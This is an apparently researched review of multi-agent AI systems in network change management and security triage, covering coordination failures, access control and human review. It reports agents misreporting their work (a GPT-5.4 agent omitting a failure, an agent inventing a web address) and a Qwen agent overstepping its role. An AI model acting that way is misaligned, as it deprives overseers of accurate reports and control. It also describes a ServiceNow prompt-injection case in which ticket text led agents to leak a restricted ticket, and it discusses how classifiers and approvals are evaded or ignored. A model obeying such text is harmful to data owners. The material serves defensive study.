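Individual agents did much better than the company as a whole. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they did their part of the single-stage tasks correctly about 88% of the time on average. Much of the gap arises because a task succeeds only if every agent involved does its part correctly. If each agent succeeds 88% of the time and their errors are independent, a task that needs three agents succeeds 68% of the time, and one that needs four succeeds 60% of the time. Yu and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that coordination is the main bottleneck.

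The knowledge-base specialist provides better evidence of bad handovers. Across the models, it succeeded in 64% of cases when it received the task directly and in 46% when the task started with another agent. The tasks in the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the run records show that agents forgot to involve the specialist or asked it to publish an article without sending the text.

Multi-stage record changes failed most often at the last stage. On average, 77% of these tasks were still correct after the first stage, 61% after the second and 25% after the third. An agent that reached the second stage had about a 79% chance of completing it, but one that reached the third had only a 40% chance. The last stage often combined several jobs with a final request to another agent. One Qwen model tended to attempt the other agent's work itself. The access controls correctly blocked it, and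 the work remained undone.

Two other failures would be serious in change management. Some agents searched for a record incorrectly, found nothing, and created a new record instead of updating the existing one. If an agent did this with a change ticket, the approval could be recorded on one ticket and the change on another. In another case, a GPT-5.4 agent failed to create a calendar event, carried on, and left the failure out of its final report, although the required format had a place for errors.

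The change engineer was one of the more reliable roles, but it only edits tickets and never acts on a network. The benchmark also does not include a single agent with access to everything for comparison, so it cannot show how much the separation hurts performance. The agents were instructed never to ask the user for information or confirmation. A company could lift that restriction, and agents that ask about unclear requests might avoid many of these errors.

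### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each design had the same tools and total budget, so communication between agents used part of a team's budget. The fourth column below is calculated from the average completion rates.

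| Design | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Failures relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with subordinate agents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
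| Coordinator, with contact between subordinates | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 in the last column is an estimate of how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the amplification at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by failed tasks. The independent agents could not correct one another because the program joined their outputs without comparing them.

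These averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, every team did worse than the single agent, which completed 56.8%, and independent agents completed only 17.0%. On the command-line tasks, which are the closest to network administration, the single agent completed 34.4% and the coordinated team 27.8%, though each model attempted only 20 of these tasks.

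Triage might benefit from a team of agents, since gathering evidence about an alert from several systems resembles the financial analysis. A firewall change looks more like the planning game, because the right rule depends on the traffic path and the existing rules. Neither comparison has been tested directly.

Other studies also find little advantage in teams when budgets are equal. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat five team designs on multi-step questions, except when the single agent became bad enough at using its context. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a gain of 1.5 percentage points for a three-role team, which could easily be due to chance.

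Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to divide a firewall change among agents. A better reason is to keep text written by outsiders away from the agent that can change the firewall.

### How errors spread through a group

Studies disagree about whether a chain of agents makes errors worse. Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured unsupported and false claims as three agents refined a text in turn. Their score for such claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, with small losses in quality and factual consistency. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single error in systems built with six common frameworks, and the error led to widespread failure.

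Both results can be true, because agents that revise a text can remove claims that look unsupported, while a planted error may look like a legitimate input. A wrong subnet in a firewall request is more like the planted error, because nothing in the message shows that it is wrong. To catch the error, the next agent has to compare the subnet with the ticket or the network.

A company can estimate how errors will spread between its agents before it connects them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how each agent in a workflow responds to faulty input, then combined the estimates to predict how errors would affect the final answer. The rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the workflow's structure. The tests used knowledge and reasoning questions and three Qwen models, so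 the figures may not apply to network work, but the procedure could.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways a group of agents can fail even though one organisation controls them all. The examples below, which apply these to network and ticket work, are hypothetical.

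| Failure | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an unexpected mistake and the others build on it | An evidence gatherer misreads a subnet; the next agent opens the wrong addresses, and a third tests the connection to them |
| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently, or context gets lost | A monitoring agent calls a link "stable" because it has stopped failing; another agent moves all traffic onto it |
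| Monoculture collapse | Agents with the same or similar models share a blind spot | A triage agent and its reviewer both take a new kind of attack for routine maintenance |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and strengthen one another's errors | One agent calls an alert harmless, two others agree, and the ticket appears to contain three opinions |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent has a wrong idea of what the others know or will do | A firewall agent deletes an old rule because it assumes that another agent has already moved the service |
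| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own target at the company's expense | A triage agent with a target for closing tickets quickly dismisses doubtful alerts |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias look alike because the agents agree on a wrong answer in both cases, but they need different remedies. Conformity bias requires communication, so a company can reduce it by hiding the first agent's opinion from the second. Hiding the opinion does not prevent monoculture collapse, because both agents had the same blind spot from the start.

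Reid and colleagues identify these failures but do not measure how often they occur. The evidence is strongest for communication failures, which EntCollabBench recorded in many runs, and weakest for mixed motives. Mixed motives may matter more when agents work together for months and adapt to one another, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Acting with someone else's rights

In all six failures, the agents may be doing only what they have permission to do, which makes borrowed authority hard to notice. Suppose an agent that sorts tickets cannot edit records but can ask another agent to edit them. The second agent checks whether it has permission to edit the record, and it does. If it doesn't also check on whose behalf the request was made, the first agent has in effect gained the right to edit. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an agent in place of the insider.

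In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published a case of this kind in ServiceNow's Now Assist agents (The Hacker News, 2025). By default, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team and could find each other and ask each other for help. They ran with the rights of the user who started the task, regardless of who wrote the text they were reading. In AppOmni's test, text in a ticket from a user with few rights caused an administrator's agents to copy the contents of a restricted ticket to a place where that user could read them, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

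ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, agreed that this was "expected behavior" under the default settings, which is why he found it alarming. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of commercial agents hosted at MIT, lists the case as risk research rather than an incident. It reports finding no third-party tests of ServiceNow's agents.

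Companies can close most of the gap with settings that already exist:

- Tools that change records or send email can run in supervised mode, so that a person sees each action before it happens.
- A system-wide override can make an agent run all its tools without supervision if any one of them may do so. It is off by default and should stay off.
- Administrators can put agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.
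- Access settings can restrict who may discover or call an agent, and what data it can reach.

AppOmni also recommends continuous monitoring of agents, a service it sells. Separate teams limit what a misled agent can get other agents to do, but they don't prevent it from being misled.

Supervised mode relies on a person to recognise a bad request. A stricter rule would let a program decide. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of actions that *x* may perform. An action would then have to lie in

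*R*(author of the text) ∩ *R*(user) ∩ *R*(each agent involved).

This rule would have blocked the copying in AppOmni's test, because whoever wrote the text had no right to read the restricted ticket. But it would also block Red Hat's port request. The application team opened that ticket because it is not allowed to change the firewall itself. An approver has to grant the missing right, which should cover only one exact change.

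### Access rules that follow a request

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, a design that tracks a request as it passes between agents. It uses mandatory access control, which means that a program outside the agents enforces rules that no agent can waive. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond those the user's request requires. Nobody can list the required actions in advance for every request, so SEAgent approximates the list with rules about where information came from and where it is going.

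1. **Labels.** Before the agents start, a language model proposes labels for every tool, and a person corrects them. The labels record what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or personal. Agents and databases also receive a label for trustworthiness.
2. **Graph.** While the agents work, the program draws a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result.
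3. **Matching.** Before a tool runs, the program compares the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific. Each policy describes a path through the graph and conditions on the labels along it.
4. **Decision.** The first policy that matches allows the action, denies it or asks the user. If no policy matches, the action goes ahead.
5. **Reset.** After each request, the program clears the graph and the agents' working context. If a later request needs earlier information, a memory component retrieves the original entries and restores the arrows that show their origin.

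One of the policies denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many agents are in between. Suppose an unverified reporting agent asks a trusted network agent to open a port. The network agent has permission to open it, but the program blocks the change because the path starts at an unverified agent.

The table compares SEAgent with unprotected agents. For ordinary tasks, the three figures are for tasks with one tool, two tools, and three or more tools.

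| Test | Unprotected | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through tool results that succeed (AgentDojo) | 39.1% | 0% |
| Attacks through stored documents that succeed (InjecAgent, extended) | 50–80% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, ordinary tasks, without memory | 70.3 / 79.3 / 63.4% | 74.7 / 71.3 / 67.9% |
| Correct tool calls, ordinary tasks, with memory | 75.8 / 74.4 / 66.7% | 77.8 / 50.0 / 77.8% |
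| Multi-agent travel tasks completed, policies off | 72.0% | 74.2% |
| Multi-agent mortgage tasks completed, policies off | 52.5% | 63.1% |

The program wrongly blocked only two ordinary tasks, and its decisions took less than a hundredth of a second in the multi-agent tests. The memory component seems to hurt performance more. With it, correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, although Ji and colleagues describe the overall decline, from 73.0% to 68.3%, as modest.

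The tests provide the least evidence about relayed requests, the problem for which a group of agents most needs such a system. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this protection with one worked example, in which an untrusted browser agent asks another agent to unlock a door. In the multi-agent benchmark, they left the tools unlabelled and switched off the policies, so the last two rows show only that the tracking and memory don't interfere with the agents' work. If the labels are right and the graph is complete, the rule will certainly match a relayed request, but it remains unknown how often it would also stop legitimate cooperation.

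In change management, a port request begins with text from a ticket and ends with a change to a firewall. If a company labels ticket text as untrusted and the firewall tool as sensitive, SEAgent's standard policies could deny every such request. If it labels the ticket system as trusted, it loses the protection. The sensible setting is "ask", with the exact change shown to the approver. But SEAgent also lets the user always allow a pattern, which creates a permanent exception. For firewall changes, a company should remove that option and reverse the default, so that a change goes ahead only if a policy allows it.

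### Protections against hostile text

Current defences reduce the risk from hostile text in logs and tickets but don't remove it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested several simple defences on one small model, GPT-4o mini, and the strongest cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. A company should therefore assume that an agent will sometimes be misled, and limit the consequences.

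AppOmni's case shows that separating agents that read from agents that act is not enough if the reader can freely call on an agent that acts. The route between them needs a gate, and the content that passes through it also matters. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, an earlier design that fixes the sequence of tool calls before any agent reads outside text. The sequence held, but one call used a false value from an outsider's message. In a firewall change, such a value could be the source address. A program should compare that address with the ticket's own fields, as the code-based gates described earlier do.

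That comparison is possible only if the system records where each piece of text came from. This record has to survive summaries and handovers, because a summary of an untrusted log is still untrusted. Xie and colleagues added a layer to the messages between agents that traces each claim back to its origin, and it suppressed the spread of errors without changing how the agents worked together. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless. A program could then reject a dismissal that rests only on fields an outsider can write, while still allowing those fields to justify an escalation.

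Fixed output fields further limit what one agent can pass to another. If the reading agent can return only a source, a destination, a port and one of three decisions, it cannot pass a paragraph of instructions to the next agent, but it can still choose the wrong decision. Fixed fields also don't guarantee an honest report. The GPT-5.4 agent in EntCollabBench, for example, left its failed calendar event out of its report. When a tool returns an error, ordinary code should copy it into the report.

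Narrow access is the most dependable of these protections because it works even when an agent is completely misled, but it can also make the agent useless. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured this on three business systems in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. On ServiceNow, their own employer's platform, agents limited to 83 specific tools completed 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, while agents that could write their own commands completed 73.6% to 79.1%. Many tasks needed an operation that wasn't among the 83 tools. The gap was much smaller on ERPNext, which had seven general tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents limited to those tools completed 55.6% of tasks, compared with 67.6% for agents that wrote their own commands. A company can therefore give an agent a few general tools and restrict the account they use, for instance by letting that account propose rules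 for one firewall and read nothing else. The server then enforces the limit, whatever command the agent writes.

Instructions in a prompt are a poor substitute for such limits. In *HARP* (2026), a test of harm in a group of finance agents, instructions alone left the agents as useful as before but hardly reduced the spread of harm. Restricting tools improved security but made the agents somewhat slower and less useful. Checking the record of the agents' actions afterwards stopped many more attacks, but it also raised false alarms, which somebody has to review.

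## Studies of people who review agents' work

Most of the safeguards described so far leave some decisions to a person, such as whether to approve a firewall rule or reopen a dismissed alert. A study can show whether that person catches an agent's mistakes only if the agent makes some during the study. Much of the research on analysts and agents instead measures how much an agent helps.

### 148 analysts with and without an agent

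The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ran an experiment in July and August 2025 with 148 people who had varying experience of security operations. It randomly assigned them to investigate two simulated alerts either by hand, using Amazon's and Microsoft's standard tools, or with an agent from Dropzone AI. The first alert concerned an Amazon cloud storage bucket, and the second, failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts.

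The accuracy figures below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and measure how many participants correctly judged whether the alert needed further action. The times come from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

| | Storage alert, by hand | Storage alert, with agent | Login alert, by hand | Login alert, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
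| Correct conclusion | 68% | 97% | 63% | 85% |
| Average time | 105 minutes | 58 minutes | 78 minutes | 30 minutes |

The Alliance also scored the completeness of each investigation against seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% among people working by hand and by 16% among those with the agent. The Alliance attributes the smaller drop to greater resistance to fatigue. But the two alerts were different tasks, and the people working by hand had spent 105 minutes on the first, compared with 58 minutes for those with the agent. Two alerts are also too few to show what happens over a whole shift.

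Dropzone says it commissioned the study. The Alliance says its own analysts processed the data and Dropzone had no influence on the content.

The experiment is probably weak evidence about oversight. None of the Alliance's public summaries mentions a case in which the agent gave a wrong verdict, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes a statement in the full report that it focused on alerts where people must "validate a malicious finding". If the agent was right both times, a participant who copied its answer would have scored full marks for accuracy.

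Participants rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 whether they worked with the agent or by hand, yet those who worked by hand were wrong about a third of the time. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether participants relied too much on the agent, although Virtualization Review takes the ratings as a sign that they did not.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

A trial at Microsoft did include wrong verdicts from the agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. Bono, who works for Microsoft, had 167 outside security analysts classify 25 emails each. One group of 52 worked without the agent. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it considered malicious at the top of the queue. A third group saw the emails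 in the same order but without verdicts.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono added some. To create a wrong dismissal, Bono labelled a malicious email "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation, such as one written for a harmless email that looked similar. Each queue contained one wrong dismissal and one false alarm. The table shows how often the analysts made the wrong decision.

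| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong decisions, verdict shown | Wrong decisions, no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (false alarm) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong dismissal) | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a wrong dismissal were 29 percentage points more likely to miss the malicious email. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but with only one such email per person, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. The order of the queue might explain part of the difference, because the wrong dismissal never appeared among the first five emails when analysts could see verdicts. The third group's error rates for these emails could have settled this, but Bono does not report them.

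The groups did not differ significantly on false alarms. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That may be right, but the data are also compatible with an increase in errors of up to about 25 points.

The verdict "not malicious" seems to have changed the analysts' caution more than their ability to tell emails apart. Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate the two, measures this ability as

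*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of malicious emails that people flag, *F* is the share of harmless emails that they flag, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Without the agent, *H* was 83% and *F* was 35%, so *d*′ was about 1.3. When analysts saw the verdict "not malicious", *H* was 54% and *F* was 14%, which gives about 1.2. They flagged fewer emails of both kinds. This was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that 95% of these verdicts were correct. But a malicious email earned four points and a harmless one only one, so they also had a reason to stay suspicious.

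Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent classifies as harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono supports this design because analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But even when analysts saw the agent's wrong verdict, they caught 54% of the wrong dismissals. They can't catch any if the emails are already closed. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Out of 100 malicious emails, analysts who review only the flagged ones would catch 70. If they also reviewed the dismissed emails, they would catch about 81, or 87 if they did so without seeing the verdict.

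The extra detections take time. If 1,000 reported emails had the same share of malicious ones as Bono's collection, the agent would dismiss about 882, of which 24 would be malicious. Analysts who reviewed all 882 at 1.8 minutes each would spend 26 hours and catch 13 of the 24, or one every two hours. (The paper gives its times per email in seconds, but its totals are consistent only if the unit is minutes.) They would also flag about 120 harmless emails. A bank might accept the extra work, while a company with few analysts might prefer to check a sample.

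### Agents in working operations centres

Two researchers from the University of South Florida joined a university's security operations centre as first-level analysts and built an agent for it. The agent gathers evidence with read-only tools and drafts the report that closes a ticket. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, workshop of the NDSS security conference, February 2026) describes a test in which the two researchers processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent.

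The average time fell from 13.1 to 8.5 minutes with the agent, a saving of 36% (the paper reports about 40%). The agent's version took 56% less time when the researchers worked by hand first, but only 4% less when they used the agent first, because they already knew the ticket on the second pass. Alternating the order balances this out, but the evidence is weak because the study used only eight tickets and two testers, who had built the tool.

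On another ticket, the agent reported an attack on a database and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst told it to check the actual traffic, which turned out to be a request for an image with "Reverse" in its file name.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 live tickets near the end of 14 months of fieldwork. They reused all or part of its draft text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. The breakdown below is derived from the paper's counts.

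| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Verdict kept | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 7 to benign, 1 to uncertain |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 to benign, 2 to malicious |
| Benign | 38 | 38 | None |

Many of the changes were sensible. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, and the agent did not. Banstola and colleagues take such corrections as a sign that analysts did not trust the agent too much. But almost all the corrections made a verdict less alarming. The analysts kept all 38 benign verdicts, and the study cannot show whether these were all right because nobody independently checked the tickets. Bono's trial gives a reason to doubt that analysts would have noticed a wrong one.

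Analysts also seldom questioned the agent. In 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent no message after the opening request. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the agent had invented it.

The analysts hardly used the agent until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Screenshots are a good safeguard against invented results because ordinary code captures them. But they cannot show that the agent skipped a search it should have made, and agents in ALERT-BENCH often dismissed attacks because they had skipped one. In 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. Anyone who reviews closed tickets should therefore have the agent's original draft as well as the filed report.

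Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), from George Mason University and the University of South Florida, propose treating such agents as apprentices that learn from their reviewers. In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, they describe how analysts would correct an agent's work and how those corrections would feed into its instructions or further training. They illustrate the idea with a preliminary case study in a real operations centre. They assume that analysts demand evidence before accepting the agent's suggestions. If the agent wrongly dismisses an attack and analysts accept this, it may learn that the attack was harmless. The paper shares authors with both field studies, so the three are not independent.

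Analysts who use a language model without an agent mostly ask it for help with smaller tasks. Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one organisation asked GPT-4 over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of the questions were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. Banstola and colleagues add that the analysts kept the decisions for themselves. Keeping the decision is easier when a model explains a command than when an agent delivers a verdict.

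### Automation bias

Bono's result is an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an engineer approves an overly broad rule because an agent recommends it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when an analyst ignores an alert because no agent escalated it.

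Experience reduces reviewers' bias toward accepting AI suggestions but does not remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

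Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before they saw the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. This rate understates the danger of wrong advice because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public.

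Some of the bias in experiments may arise because participants have no reason to care about the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. This is a fair objection to many studies with online volunteers, but Bono's participants were professional analysts doing a familiar task for performance-related pay.

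In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people who were not professional analysts classified emails or network traffic with and without a language model's help. They did better with help, but they accepted confident answers more readily whether or not those answers were correct. Each person judged only four to six items. In the network task, the assisted part always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

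The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many approval systems let reviewers accept a change with one click but require a written reason to reject it. A company could ask for a short reason in both cases.

*Trusting the Tool* describes two other remedies from earlier research. People rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help when they make checking much easier than doing the task, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. For a firewall change, a computed list of the addresses that would gain access is therefore a better aid than a persuasive paragraph from the model.

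### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests for approval may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best data come from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

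A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. It also doesn't necessarily show that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions in a prepared environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

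The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They rejected 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or 5%. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. As with the agents in ALERT-BENCH, the two checks tended to miss the same cases.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it can work without interruptions. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so an engineer who reviews five firewall changes a day may do much better than they did. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

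Many users avoid the approval requests altogether. About half of those who use Anthropic's agent from the command line have created a rule that automatically allows certain commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.

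The content of approval requests can be as much of a problem as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that harmed users' files. Failures of user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### How many minutes a reviewer has

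Whether careful review is possible depends first on arithmetic. The time available for each item is

minutes per item = (reviewers × minutes each can spend) / items.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts a day and its triage agent escalates 127 of them, as AIDA would at the error rates calculated earlier. Three analysts can each spend six hours a day on reviews, or 1,080 minutes in total. The table compares three workloads, assuming a proper review takes ten minutes. In the university operations centre, the three most frequent users of the agent spent a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, including interruptions.

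| What the analysts review | Items a day | Minutes available per item | Analysts needed at 10 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 127 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Escalations and 100 dismissals | 227 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Every alert | 10,000 | 0.1 (about 6 seconds) | 278 |

Three analysts can almost keep up with the escalations but have no time to review dismissals. Reviewing every dismissal is not feasible, even at one minute each. The number of analysts needed also depends heavily on what counts as a review. In the Cloud Security Alliance's experiment, an investigation took at least 30 minutes on average, even with an agent. At that rate, the 127 escalations alone would need more than ten analysts.

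A company that exceeds its review capacity rarely notices, because analysts spend less time on each item and the queue still empties. It should therefore set a minimum review time for each type of item and limit the agent's output to match, or hire more reviewers.

### Samples of dismissed tickets

Reviewing a random sample of dismissals is the obvious compromise, and the only one of these measures that can reveal mistakes nobody expected. But attacks are rare, so a sample will seldom include a missed one. If 10 of the 10,000 alerts come from attacks and the agent misses four of them, as ALERT-BENCH's simplest agent would, a daily sample of 100 dismissals will include a missed attack about once every 25 days. With AIDA's lower miss rate, it would take most of a year for one to appear in the sample.

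Reviewers may also find no attacks in a sample of dismissed alerts even though the agent has missed some. If *n* randomly chosen dismissals contain no attacks, the share of attacks among all dismissals could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the share is at most 1 in 10,000, analysts would have to review 30,000 dismissals, or 100 a day for 300 days, without finding an attack. Even then, the agent could be dismissing one in ten of the alerts that come from real attacks.

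A company can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling risky dismissals more heavily. In ALERT-BENCH, dismissals after empty searches were twice as likely as other dismissals to be missed attacks. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ dismissals and analysts find *a*ₕ attacks in a random sample of *n*ₕ, the estimated total of missed attacks is the sum of *a*ₕ × *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ over all groups. Every group needs some sampling, even those that seem safe, because the agent's worst errors may be there.

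The estimate also assumes that the reviewers recognise attacks. Bono's results suggest that they should not see the agent's verdict first. But if the sample arrives as a separate list, they know that the agent dismissed every ticket on it. Mixing the sampled tickets with the escalated ones, and showing the verdict only after the reviewer has decided, would avoid this.

### Which review designs researchers have tested

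| Design | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands | Attention declines as requests accumulate |
| Approve a whole plan | Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans | Nobody has measured how many bad plans they accept |
| Approve by risk | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted commands but missed 17% of 52 real ones | A risky action with a low rating never reaches a person |
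| Review everything, with the verdict shown | Bono's analysts caught 54% of wrong dismissals | Automation bias, and too many items |
| Review everything, without the verdict | Bono's analysts caught 83% of the same emails | More false alarms |
| Sample dismissed items | None of these studies tested it | Attacks are rare |
| Plant known test cases | Bono and Anthropic used it to measure reviewers | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

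Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, which suggests that people think harder about one substantial decision than about many small ones. But users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous. Red Hat's pull request resembles a plan, since the engineer sees the whole proposed change at once.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) described risk-based approval as the only design that promises both security and few interruptions, and noted that no product used it. Anthropic's auto mode, the default for many of the company's users since August, comes close to this design. The paper also cites an alternative from Anthropic that cut permission requests by 84% by letting a coding agent work freely inside an isolated environment. A network agent could similarly draft and test changes freely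 in an emulator, so a person would only have to approve the final change.

Planting test cases is the most practical way for a company to measure its reviewers, because the company knows the right answer and does not have to wait for a real attack. For triage, it can add alerts from an old attack to the queue with a wrong dismissal attached. For network changes, it can submit a request with a rule that admits the client's whole segment, and block the rule from being deployed even if the engineer approves it. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text that its testers saw. With five planted cases a week, a company would have 60 after 12 weeks, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 10 percentage points. Nobody has tested whether reviewers become more careful when they know that some errors are planted.

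## Reports from companies and surveys of practitioners

Some companies already let agents work on live networks and real alerts. Their reports cover months of operation and describe problems that no benchmark designer anticipated. But the companies choose what to publish, and most of the writers helped build the systems they describe.

### How Azure's agents repair a network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), whose only author works at Microsoft Azure Networking, describes agents that repair a large cloud network, often without asking anyone first. They handle incidents on routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls, such as failed hardware, software bugs and settings that have drifted from the intended ones. This is mostly repair work, so there is usually a known good state to return to, whereas a request for new access, like the one in Red Hat's workflow,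 has no such state.

Four specialised agents handle each incident in turn:

1. The Intake Agent classifies the incident, judges its urgency, adds information about the surrounding network and decides whether the system may handle it.
2. The Planning Agent identifies the most likely cause, chooses a remedy and writes a plan with criteria for success and conditions for stopping.
3. The Execution Agent locks the devices it needs, records their state, and applies the plan step by step while checking intermediate results.
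4. The Verification Agent runs health checks, compares the devices with the plan's expected outcome, watches for a relapse and triggers a rollback if something is wrong.

If an agent fails to respond in time, the system escalates the incident to an engineer.

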